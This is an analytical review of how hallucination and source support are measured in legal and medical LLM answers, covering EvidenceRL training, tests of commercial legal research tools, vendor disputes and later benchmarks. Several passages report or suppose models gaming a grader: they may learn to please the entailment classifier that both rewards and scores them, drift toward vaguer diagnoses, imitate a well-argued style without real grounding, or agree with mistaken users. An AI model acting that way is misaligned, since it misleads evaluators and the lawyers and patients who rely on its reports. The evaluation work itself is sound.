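| Premise | Score |
|---|---|
| History and ultrasound report | +0.85 |
| History and physical examination | +0.80 |
| History and chest X-ray report | −0.90 |
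| **Maximum-magnitude score** | **−0.90** |
| **Average score** | **+0.25** |

The maximum-magnitude rule suits medical records because most sections have little to do with any one diagnosis. If an ultrasound scan confirms the diagnosis with a score of +0.95 and four irrelevant sections score 0, the average is only +0.19. But under the maximum-magnitude rule, a single misreading can decide the result. The X-ray report in the table might record only that the lungs are clear, which does not rule out heart failure. If the classifier had scored it −0.84 instead of −0.90, the maximum-magnitude score would have changed from −0.90 to +0.85.

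Each bar exam question has one gold passage, so the program splits the model's argument into sentences and scores each against the passage. Tamo and colleagues say that no entailment model for legal text is publicly available, and they use one trained on general English. A good argument can have a low average under this procedure because a sentence that applies the rule to the facts, such as "Pauline is a public figure", does not follow from a passage that states only the rule. This may explain the low average scores in law. Even Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the untrained models, averaged +0.14, while its mean maximum-magnitude score was +0.50.

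### Six outcomes and one ratio

Every answer falls into one of six cells, based on whether it is correct and which of three ranges its support score falls in. Cut-offs of +0.5 and −0.5 on the maximum-magnitude score separate the ranges. In medicine, each of the three diagnoses counts separately.

| Support score | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Above +0.5 | Evidence-based | Reasoning failure |
| From −0.5 to +0.5 | Weakly supported | Weakly supported |
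| Below −0.5 | Lucky guess | Hallucination |

The published results have a single column for weakly supported answers, which must include both right and wrong ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on the bar exam, the evidence-based, weakly supported and lucky answers add up to 83% of the total, but the model got only 57% right.

If the answer key in the worked example lists heart failure as the correct diagnosis, the model's diagnosis would be a lucky guess under the maximum-magnitude rule and weakly supported under the average rule.

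Tamo and colleagues summarize the right-hand side of their concern, correct answers that lack support, in a figure they call Faithfulness:

- Faithfulness ratio = evidence-based answers ÷ all right answers

The ratio of evidence-based right answers to all right answers ignores wrong answers, so it can improve while a model gets worse. If 22 of a model's 67 right answers are evidence-based, the ratio is 33%. If the model then gets 20 of the other 45 questions wrong, the ratio rises to 47% (22 of 47), although the number of evidence-based right answers hasn't changed.

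### Right answers without support on the bar exam

Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 57.3% of the bar exam questions correctly, but only 32.8% of those correct answers counted as evidence-based. Llama-3.3-70B did better on both measures, with 82.1% and 61.5%. GPT-oss-120B was nearly as accurate, at 77.8%, but its Faithfulness ratio was 42.9%, and 17.9% of all its answers were lucky guesses.

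Tamo and colleagues report 173 questions in this test, but their percentages fit 117 better. For example, 67 out of 117 is 57.3%, and no whole number out of 173 gives that figure. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (Butler, Butler and Malec, 2025) also lists 117 questions for this exam set, and the data page, *Bar Exam QA (MTEB format)*, identifies them as the set's test split. If the test had 117 questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 67 correctly, of which 22 were evidence-based, 15 were lucky guesses and 30 were weakly supported.

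A low ratio does not necessarily mean that the model ignored the gold passage, because it may never have seen it. Tamo and colleagues label these results "reasoning only", and in their prompt for answering without retrieval they ask the model to rely on its own legal knowledge. In that case, the ratio measures how often an argument from memory agrees with a passage that a law student chose. Zheng and colleagues note that courts restate common rules in many cases, so an argument that relies on another valid authority could score as unsupported, as could one that relies on an exception.

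The models may also have been trained on the questions. Zheng and colleagues found that these past exam questions appear in the training portion of MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. A model that has memorized an answer can get it right without a good argument, so some of the unsupported answers may be memorized.

### Training against the score

EvidenceRL uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't require anyone to write ideal answers for the model to copy. For each training case, the model writes eight answers, and a program scores each one and compares its score with the group's average. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

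Each answer earns three rewards:

- **Format** is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.
- **Correctness** is the share of the first three diagnoses that match the key, or, in law, 1 for the right letter and 0 for a wrong one.
- **Grounding** is the support score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In medicine it uses the maximum-magnitude rule, averaged over three diagnoses, and in law it is the average over the sentences of the argument.

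Grounding has a weight of 2, and format and correctness each have a weight of 1, so the maximum total is 4. These weights allow a wrong answer to score higher than a right one. If the rescaling is linear, a wrong legal answer with a fully supported argument earns 3 points, with 1 for format, none for correctness and 2 for grounding. A right answer whose argument the passage neither supports nor contradicts also earns 3, and a right answer with a fully contradicted argument earns 2.

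Tamo and colleagues compared EvidenceRL with four other methods, two of which also change the model's parameters.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. Tamo and colleagues collected answers from all eight models and kept those in which at least two of the first three diagnoses were evidence-based. This gave them 4,534 examples from 2,634 patients.

In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. For each patient, the researchers paired the answer with the highest support score with the one with the lowest, and kept 2,292 pairs with a wide gap in scores. They did not check whether the preferred answer was correct.

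The other two methods don't change the model's parameters. With Self-RAG, the model makes its diagnoses and then rates its confidence in each. If any rating is low, a search finds three passages from a collection of cardiology texts, and the model uses them to make its diagnoses again. With self-consistency, the model answers ten times, and a program groups similar diagnoses and keeps the five groups with the most votes.

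### Results for the cardiac cases

EvidenceRL helped Llama-3.2-3B the most. The share of its diagnoses that were evidence-based rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, and F1@3 rose from 37.0 to 54.5. Lucky guesses fell from 6.2% to 3.4%, and hallucinations fell by nearly four fifths, to 2.4%. On F1@3, this 3-billion-parameter model narrowly beat Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 51.3. The comparison was uneven because the larger model had not been trained on these hospital records or their codes.

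Neither method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged matched this result. Self-RAG reduced F1@3 slightly, to 36.5, and cut the average support score from 45.3 to 24.4 (on a scale where 100 is full support). Tamo and colleagues suggest that the retrieved passages distracted the model because it had not learned to evaluate them. Self-consistency improved support but had a larger share of reasoning failures than EvidenceRL.

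Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average support score of Gemma-3-27B from 37.1 to 1.2, although every training example had passed a test for support. Tamo and colleagues conclude that the model learned to imitate the style of a well-argued answer without linking the diagnosis to evidence. They describe its accuracy as similar to before, but they report an F1@3 of 36.6 after fine-tuning and, elsewhere in the paper, 52.2 before it. The classifier labeled about 40% of the fine-tuned model's diagnoses as contradicted by the record. This is surprisingly high for a model trained to cite the record, and the classifier may have been reacting partly to the style of the answers.

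Preference training was a closer rival. The table compares it with EvidenceRL on the five models. Apart from F1@3, the figures are percentages.

| Model | F1@3, preference | F1@3, EvidenceRL | Evidence-based, preference | Evidence-based, EvidenceRL | Faithfulness ratio, preference | Faithfulness ratio, EvidenceRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 54.5 | 37.9 | 61.6 | 82.2 | 87.5 |
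| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 | 53.9 | 39.5 | 55.3 | 76.7 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 46.3 | 46.8 | 47.6 | 42.4 | 86.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.9 | 49.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 65.6 | 65.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53.1 | 54.9 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 77.7 | 69.0 |

For the two Llama models, EvidenceRL gave much better accuracy and many more evidence-based diagnoses than preference training. The two methods did about equally well on Gemma-3-12B. On the other two Gemma models, preference training produced more evidence-based diagnoses, a much higher Faithfulness ratio and nearly the same accuracy. Tamo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the preferred answers sometimes came from stronger models than the one in training.

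The table also shows why the Faithfulness ratio is not enough on its own. Llama-3.2-3B had similar ratios after preference training (82.2%) and after EvidenceRL (87.5%), but only 37.9% of its diagnoses were both correct and supported after preference training, compared with 61.6% after EvidenceRL.

To see what the grounding reward contributed, Tamo and colleagues trained three of the models again with only the format and correctness rewards.

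| Model | F1@3 without grounding reward | F1@3 with it | Average support without | Average support with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.5 | 54.5 | 56.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.7 | 46.8 | 39.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.2 | 49.3 | 25.8 | 38.0 |

Rewarding correctness alone raised the support score of Llama-3.2-3B from 45.3 to 56.4, about a third of the total improvement. Adding the grounding reward produced the rest, but across the three models it lowered F1@3, which measures agreement with the answer key, by 3 to 5 points compared with rewarding correctness alone. Tamo and colleagues say that EvidenceRL does not sacrifice accuracy, which is true for Llama-3.2-3B compared with the untrained model.

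### A second classifier

The same entailment model supplied the grounding reward during training and the support scores in the final test. A model trained this way could learn to write sentences that this particular classifier scores highly, whether or not they fit the record any better. To check for this, Tamo and colleagues rescored the cardiac answers with DeBERTa-v3-large, an entailment model that was not used in that training.

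The gains persisted under the second classifier but were smaller. Across the five models, the share of evidence-based diagnoses rose by 1 to 16 percentage points, the Faithfulness ratio rose by 1 to 15.5 points, and hallucinations fell by 0.3 to 1.8 points. The largest gain in evidence-based diagnoses was about half the 29.8 points that Llama-3.2-3B had gained under the original classifier.

Tamo and colleagues think the gains shrank because DeBERTa was not trained on biomedical text and so misses some medical support. The trained models may also have adapted to the first classifier. All five models improved under both classifiers, which suggests that at least part of the effect is real, though one model gained only one point. Having doctors read a sample of the answers could help distinguish the two explanations.

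### Patient 29017807

One patient's case shows what the scores can miss. A man with diabetes and chronic kidney disease came to hospital with chest pain and breathlessness. His troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, was raised at 4.67. Doctors found a 90% narrowing in one of his main heart arteries and an 80% narrowing in another, and opened the first with a stent. The answer key lists acute myocardial infarction, heart failure, chronic ischemic heart disease, and hypertensive chronic kidney disease.

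Tamo and colleagues compared the answers that Llama-3.2-3B gave for this patient under each method.

| Method | First diagnosis | Its support score | Diagnoses on the key | Average support, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvidenceRL | Myocardial ischemia | +0.93 | 5 of 5 | +0.76 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | NSTEMI | −0.35 | 4 of 5 | −0.87 |
| No training | Coronary artery disease | +0.14 | 3 of 5 | −0.69 |
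| Self-RAG | Coronary artery disease | −0.34 | 3 of 5 | −0.86 |
| Self-consistency | Coronary artery disease | +0.08 | 4 of 5 | +0.08 |

NSTEMI is a type of acute myocardial infarction, the first diagnosis on the answer key. The fine-tuned model argued for NSTEMI from the raised troponin, which it correctly described as a sign of dying heart muscle, and from a stress test that had shown poor blood flow to part of the heart. A cardiologist would look for this kind of evidence, but the classifier scored the argument −0.35, which is within the weakly supported band but on the side of contradiction.

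The EvidenceRL model cited the same troponin level and a similar stress test result for "myocardial ischemia", and scored +0.93. Ischemia is a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and it becomes an infarction when some of the muscle dies. Ischemia is therefore the safer claim, and the evidence supports it, but it is less informative because the troponin level points to an infarction. A reward based on this score could teach a model to give vaguer diagnoses.

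The scores also did not reflect an apparent factual error. The untrained model cited a 50% narrowing of the second artery, but the published summary of the record gives 80%. Its argument still scored +0.14, well above the argument for NSTEMI.

The count of correct diagnoses is also generous, because a model can get credit twice for naming one disease in different words. The EvidenceRL model got five out of five, but the answer key has only four entries, so at least two of its diagnoses must have matched the same entry.

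### Results for the bar exam after training

The table gives percentages before and after Tamo and colleagues trained four models in law with EvidenceRL. They do not report the share of answers that were wrong but supported, so the last column is what remains after subtracting the four categories they do report.

| Model | Right | Evidence-based | Lucky guesses | Faithfulness ratio | Wrong but supported |
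|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.7 → 50.4 | 13.7 → 26.5 | 9.4 → 6.0 | 32.0 → 55.9 | 15.4 → 20.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 → 60.7 | 18.8 → 41.0 | 12.8 → 4.3 | 32.8 → 67.6 | 6.8 → 22.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.9 → 48.7 | 19.7 → 26.5 | 6.8 → 6.8 | 41.1 → 54.4 | 18.8 → 21.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.7 → 60.7 | 22.2 → 37.6 | 12.0 → 9.4 | 36.6 → 62.0 | 17.1 → 23.1 |

The study's text gives 43.3% for Llama-3.1-8B's lucky guesses after training, but the results table has 4.3%, which fits the other figures. The first row has a smaller inconsistency, since 26.5% and 50.4% imply a ratio of about 53%, not 55.9%.

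Accuracy hardly changed for three of the four models. Llama-3.1-8B got four more answers right out of 117, a gain well within the margin of error of about nine percentage points. Its evidence-based answers increased much more, from 22 to 48.

Its supported wrong answers rose too, from 8 to 26. The reward weights would encourage this, since a wrong answer with a well-supported argument can earn as much as a right one with a neutral argument. The category depends on the most extreme sentence score, so a model that restates the rule accurately in one sentence and then misapplies it can also produce a supported wrong answer. Tamo and colleagues warn that a well-cited argument may look authoritative when its conclusion is wrong.

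The gains in law also depend on a single classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, which both supplied the reward and graded the results. Tamo and colleagues report the second check only for the cardiac cases, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in law would remain under a different grader.

Even if these scores are accurate, they are poor predictors of which answers are right. Llama-3.3-70B gave 72 answers with supported arguments, and 59 of them (82%) were right, the same as its accuracy on the whole test. After training, Llama-3.1-8B got 65% of its supported answers right, compared with 61% of all its answers. Similarly, in cardiac diagnosis, 72% of the supported diagnoses from Llama-3.2-3B after EvidenceRL matched the key, compared with 70% of all its diagnoses. In law, this is probably because the gold passage contains the rule, but the right choice depends on how the rule applies to the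 facts. In medicine, the key may be incomplete, because a diagnosis can follow from the record and still be missing from the codes.

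## Scoring legal answers against valid authority

An entailment model can mark a legal answer as supported by a passage that is not valid authority, because the passage does contain the statement. The passage may come from a case that a later court overruled, or from a state with a different rule. The statement may also be one side's argument, which the court went on to reject.

Magesh and colleagues give an example from American abortion law. For thirty years, courts tested abortion restrictions against the "undue burden" standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, and courts now apply rational basis review, which restrictions can survive much more easily. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI, a LexisNexis research tool, when the undue burden standard applies. It presented the standard as current law and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a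 real case that does describe *Casey* and that no court had overturned. LexisNexis's citation checker displayed a positive symbol beside *Reynolds*.

The researchers also asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It gave a working link to *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by a different judge that had nothing to do with the question. The search had probably matched the name of the plaintiff, William Luther, and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the short court order.

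*Casey* failed because of its date, but authorities can also fail for other reasons. According to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), whether an authority supports a claim depends on the source's wording and status, and on the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. In the deposit example, a neighbouring state's statute might entail "21 days", but it is no more valid for this tenant than the repealed one.

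### Correctness first, then groundedness

Early tests in law measured whether answers were true, without checking whether the cited sources supported them. In 2023, Dahl and colleagues asked general-purpose models more than 800,000 questions about American cases and compared the answers with known facts. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a review for lawyers, gives the hallucination rates for three of those models, all now long out of date: 58% for GPT-4, 69% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for Llama 2.

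Magesh and colleagues added that check. Their graders code each response in two steps:

1. **Correctness.** A response is correct if it is accurate and relevant, even if it answers only part of the question. A single false statement makes it incorrect. If the tool declines to answer or replies with something irrelevant, the response is a refusal.
2. **Groundedness.** Graders take this step only for correct responses. A response is grounded if its key statements cite valid and relevant authority, misgrounded if it cites a source that does not support them or does not apply, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

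The two codes together give one of three final labels. The researchers illustrate them with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| Response | Correctness | Groundedness | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
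| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Not coded | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that" | Refusal | Not coded | Incomplete |

A correct answer without a citation is incomplete because a lawyer needs the authority, but it is not hallucinated because it asserts nothing false. The coding also ignores whether the model followed the passages it received. This suits a test of a finished product, since a lawyer given a wrong answer does not care which component failed.

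Some of the labels are strict. An answer that relies on an overruled case counts as misgrounded, even though the case can still be a useful starting point for research. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that groundedness may be a matter of degree.

### A test of three commercial products

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before running the evaluation, so that they could not later choose questions the tools had failed. The questions fall into four groups:

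- **General research (80 questions)** covers legal doctrines, what particular cases decided, and bar exam problems.
- **Jurisdiction or time (70)** covers recent changes in the law and points on which federal appeals courts disagree.
- **False premises (22)** includes a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached a solar panel.
- **Factual recall (30)** asks for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

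They put the questions to Lexis+ AI and to two products from Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they tested GPT-4 without search and told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

People with legal training graded every response by hand rather than automatically, because the evidence of an error is often missing from the cited document. An old opinion, for example, doesn't show that a later court overruled it. To check the labels' consistency, a fourth evaluator relabelled 48 responses using only the written instructions and agreed with the original label on 41 (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77.

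The table gives the results as percentages of all questions.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19 | 62 | Over 17 |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions. All three products hallucinated less often, but the comparison favours them because GPT-4 had no documents to search and was instructed to sound definite.

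Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's overall hallucination rate only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Among complete answers, about 21% from Lexis+ AI were hallucinated, compared with 44% from Westlaw and nearly half from Ask Practical Law AI.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, but length probably explains only part of its higher hallucination rate. If Lexis+ AI's answers had averaged 350 words with the same error rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have been hallucinated, compared with 44% of Westlaw's.

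### Causes of the errors

The products show users which documents the search found, so the researchers could compare those documents with the answers. From this they inferred four causes of hallucination. The table shows the percentage of each product's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. One answer can have several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
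| Poor retrieval | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| Inapplicable authority | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| Reasoning error | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6 | 0 | 3 |

In a typical retrieval failure, Lexis+ AI answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, by relying on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. In an example of inapplicable authority, an answer about a bankruptcy deadline cited a case about deadlines in tax court.

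Westlaw more often found relevant documents but misread them. It reported that the Supreme Court had treated collateral as a return of part of a fraudulently obtained loan, when the Court had held the opposite. In another answer, it stated that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the defendant, which ran the game.

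Westlaw also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the system wrote its text first, then added citations and left out any case that Westlaw's validity checker had flagged. If so, a safeguard against citing bad law made the bad law harder to check, because it removed the citation while the rule stayed in the answer.

Agreement with mistaken users was the rarest cause of errors here, although the LLRX review calls it one of the most dangerous patterns in legal AI. The tools often corrected false premises, and they were more accurate on these questions than on any other type.

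### The vendors' definitions and objections

The companies had used narrower definitions of hallucination to advertise their products. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, explained in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that "linked" means the user can open the source, and that a missing link means LexisNexis could not validate the citation. The answer about Judge Wilgarten meets that standard, and Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question would too. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use the word "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. Another defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false", which would exclude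 a correct answer with an irrelevant citation.

Thomson Reuters also objected to the choice of product. The first version of the study, released in May 2024, included Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool. The company said Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for researching cases and statutes. LawNext noted that the study had quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero", although the executive was talking about the Westlaw tool. In one of the study's examples, the researchers asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*. She had not, but according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), Ask Practical Law AI attributed the dissent to her views on international copyright. A law firm's knowledge manager put the same question to the Westlaw tool, which corrected the mistake.

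Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, which he said illustrated the industry's lack of transparency. The company then granted access. Critics had wanted this tool included and had called another one unsuitable. In the new test, the Westlaw tool produced hallucinated answers at nearly twice the rate of the other tool.

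Mike Dahn, who heads product management for Westlaw, responded on a Thomson Reuters blog that the company's internal tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions its customers ask. He suggested that the study had used types of question the company rarely or never sees. Magesh and colleagues agree that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use, since only the vendors know what lawyers ask. They were testing whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, as the advertising implied. Their results by question type weaken Dahn's explanation. The tools were most accurate on false-premise questions, which are probably the least like ordinary research, and still hallucinated often on general research questions. Thomson Reuters did not publish the data behind its 90% figure, so outsiders cannot compare the two tests.

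LexisNexis said that the researchers had never contacted it, that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that it had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the tests. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) also used the study as marketing, advertising an accuracy more than three times that of the Thomson Reuters product, meaning Ask Practical Law AI.

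The two sides also disagree about how much harm a bad citation does. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) prefers the word "errors", partly because many people take "hallucination" to mean only invention. Dahn considers a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer low-risk, because a researcher who opens the case will notice the mistake. Magesh and colleagues consider such references potentially worse than invented cases.

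Both arguments depend on whether people read the cases. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) read them and reported that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. Other users are less careful. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes how a federal appeals court found false quotations attributed to real authorities in a brief prepared with Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel. Dahn accepts that even if only 1% of answers contained errors, users would have to check every answer.

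### Tests of newer products

The 2024 figures are weak evidence about the tools lawyers can buy now. LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel that August. Neither company took part in the most prominent later comparison of legal research tools, which the benchmarking company Vals AI published in October 2025.

An earlier Vals report, from February 2025, included an older version of CoCounsel, but its seven tasks, such as summarizing documents and analysing transcripts, did not include legal research. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from that report, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in to the October report and that a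 third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication. Vals allows any vendor to withdraw before publication, so the published results may over-represent products that did well.

Vals AI's October report, *VLAIR*, covers ChatGPT and three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms supplied about 200 questions with reference answers. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product each came from. They scored accuracy separately from "authoritativeness", meaning whether the citations were relevant and valid. Lawyers working without generative AI answered the same questions.

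| Participant | Accuracy (%) | Authoritativeness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three legal products, average | 80 | 76 |
| ChatGPT, with web search | 80 | 70 |

The lawyers scored 71% for accuracy, and all four AI products beat them on authoritativeness too. The accuracy scores don't show how many responses contained errors, because graders could give partial credit and a response could lose marks for leaving something out. The LLRX review nonetheless concludes from them that about one response in five contains errors. The averages also don't show how many answers were both right and properly cited. Even if 80% and 76% were shares of answers, the share that were both could be anywhere from 56% to 76%.

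Every participant struggled with the one question that required a survey of all fifty states. ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct and complete answers but cited weak sources, while Counsel Stack timed out. According to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis now market AI tools specifically for such surveys.

Thomson Reuters (2026) has since described an internal "factuality" score that comes closer to checking support. An LLM judge extracts the claims in a research report and checks whether the cited sources provide evidence for each. This would catch a misread case, but as described it would not necessarily catch the *Casey* error, because *Reynolds* does describe the undue burden standard. A separate completeness score, based on experts' lists of what a good answer should contain, might catch that error.

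Most of the other legal tests that include more recent models do not check authority. Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026), which ranks models on legal reasoning tasks, in October 2026 with an accuracy of 88.56%. Most LegalBench tasks supply the text to analyse, so a model does not have to find a source or judge whether it is still valid. Better models also do not always cite more reliably. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that invented or inaccurate citations did not decline consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

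### One set of answers, four hallucination rates

Hallucination rates depend on how hallucination is defined, and the bar exam results for Llama-3.1-8B before Tamo and colleagues trained it with EvidenceRL show how much. Assuming 117 questions, the model got 67 right and 50 wrong.

| What counts as a hallucination | Answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the passage contradicts | 12 | 10.3% |
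| All answers that the passage contradicts | 27 | 23.1% |
| All wrong answers | 50 | 42.7% |
| All answers that the passage does not clearly support | 87 | 74.4% |

Tamo and colleagues report a rate of 10.3% under the narrowest of these definitions. Magesh and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination, which would make the rate at least 42.7%. It could be higher because their graders read the whole response, so they would also fail a model that chose the right letter but misstated the law or cited a case that did not support its argument. The definitions in the second and last rows follow the summarization tradition, in which hallucination does not depend on whether an answer is true.

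Llama-3.1-8B got more than 40% of its multiple-choice questions wrong, so its lower published figure (10.3%, compared with 17% for Lexis+ AI) does not show that it is more reliable.

### Separating search errors from writing errors

A single hallucination rate also doesn't show developers which part of a system to fix. Magesh and colleagues could only infer causes from the outside because the products they tested were closed. For *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) built their own systems so that they could change one part at a time. They divided a guide to criminal law for judges in Victoria, Australia, into 4,876 passages and wrote 100 questions, each with a model answer and the passage that best supports it. They tested every combination of three embedding models, which search by meaning, and two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

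An LLM judge decides whether each answer is correct and whether the retrieved passages support it, and a program records whether the search found the labelled passage. The researchers then sort failures in a fixed order:

1. If the retrieved passages do not support the answer, it is a **hallucination**, even if it is correct.
2. If the answer is supported but wrong, and the search missed the labelled passage, it is a **retrieval error**.
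3. If the answer is supported but wrong, and the search found the passage, it is a **reasoning error**.

The table gives percentages of the 100 questions.

| Embedding model | Language model | Correct | Supported | Labelled passage found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95 | 95 | 86 |
| Kanon 2 | GPT-5.2 | 93 | 97 | 86 |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77 | 96 | 52 |
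| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | GPT-5.2 | 76 | 87 | 52 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75 | 92 | 53 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | GPT-5.2 | 73 | 82 | 53 |

Changing the embedding model made much more difference than changing the language model. Correctness averaged 94% with Kanon 2 and about 75% with the other two, while the two language models differed by less than two points. Better search also reduced hallucinations. An average of 10.75% of answers lacked support with the two weaker embedding models, compared with 4% with Kanon 2. Butler and Butler conclude that many apparent hallucinations begin with failed searches.

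The results also show why a missed passage should not count as an error by itself. With OpenAI's embedding model, the search found only 52 of the labelled passages, but Gemini answered 77 questions correctly. Gemini therefore gave at least 25 correct answers without the labelled passage. Only four answers lacked support, so other passages supported at least 21 of those 25.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Butler and Butler work for Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2. They wrote the questions to share as few words as possible with the relevant passages, which makes the search unusually hard. GPT-5.2 graded all the answers, including its own, although an internal review put its grading accuracy at 99%. The finding may not apply to every product. In the 2024 tests, poor retrieval contributed to only 20% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, while reasoning errors contributed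 to 61%.

Legal RAG Bench also uses computer scientists' definition of support, which counts an answer as supported if the passages supplied to the system back it up. All its passages come from one guide to the law of one state, so it doesn't test whether systems can choose a current case over an overruled one.

### Applicable sources and the decision to answer

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, test whether a source applies, and also whether the system should have answered at all. Their 2,000 questions concern residential tenancies in New South Wales, Australia, and they kept 300 for the final test. Two legal experts graded the responses, with a kappa of 0.78. They judged three things:

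- **Legal correctness** requires the right issue, jurisdiction and rule, along with any conditions that could change the answer.
- **Evidence integrity** requires that a reader can find the cited source, that it applies to this kind of tenancy, and that it supports the claim.
- **Decision safety** requires the right kind of response, which may be to answer, ask for a missing fact, abstain, or refer the person to someone who can help.

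In the deposit example, the limit changed last year, so the answer may depend on when the tenant moved out. If the tenant has not given a date, a system should ask for it, even though "30 days" would often be right.

A response is trustworthy only if it passes every check that applies to it and has no "hard failures". Hard failures include materially wrong law, a source from the wrong jurisdiction, an untraceable citation, an unsupported deadline or amount, and answering when the system should have asked a question or abstained.

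Liang and colleagues started with a basic RAG system using Llama 3.1 8B and added safeguards one at a time. Each row of the table includes the safeguards from the rows above it, and the figures are percentages.

| System | Accuracy | Trustworthy | Hard failures | Claims supported | Right kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | 82.3 | 58.7 | 20.7 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| Checks that sources apply | 83.0 | 65.7 | 15.7 | 77.8 | 68.7 |
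| Selects evidence before writing | 83.7 | 72.0 | 11.7 | 84.5 | 69.0 |
| Checks claims against sources | 83.7 | 78.0 | 8.0 | 91.2 | 69.0 |
| Can ask, abstain or refer | 84.0 | 82.3 | 5.7 | 92.0 | 88.7 |

Accuracy barely changed, and the difference between the first and last rows is not statistically significant. But the share of trustworthy responses rose by almost 24 percentage points. In the basic system, at least 71 of the 300 responses matched the reference answer but failed another requirement. Checking whether sources applied to the tenant's situation removed about a quarter of the hard failures but raised accuracy by less than one point.

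Two of the rows do not fit the published definitions. A response must be the right kind to count as trustworthy, so the trustworthy share should never exceed the figure in the last column. With claim checking, 78.0% of responses were counted as trustworthy but only 69.0% were the right kind, so at least 27 were counted as trustworthy despite being the wrong kind. The experts may have accepted some responses that differed from the expected kind, such as a cautious answer where the answer key specified a question. If so, the trustworthy rate reflects a more lenient standard than the published definition.

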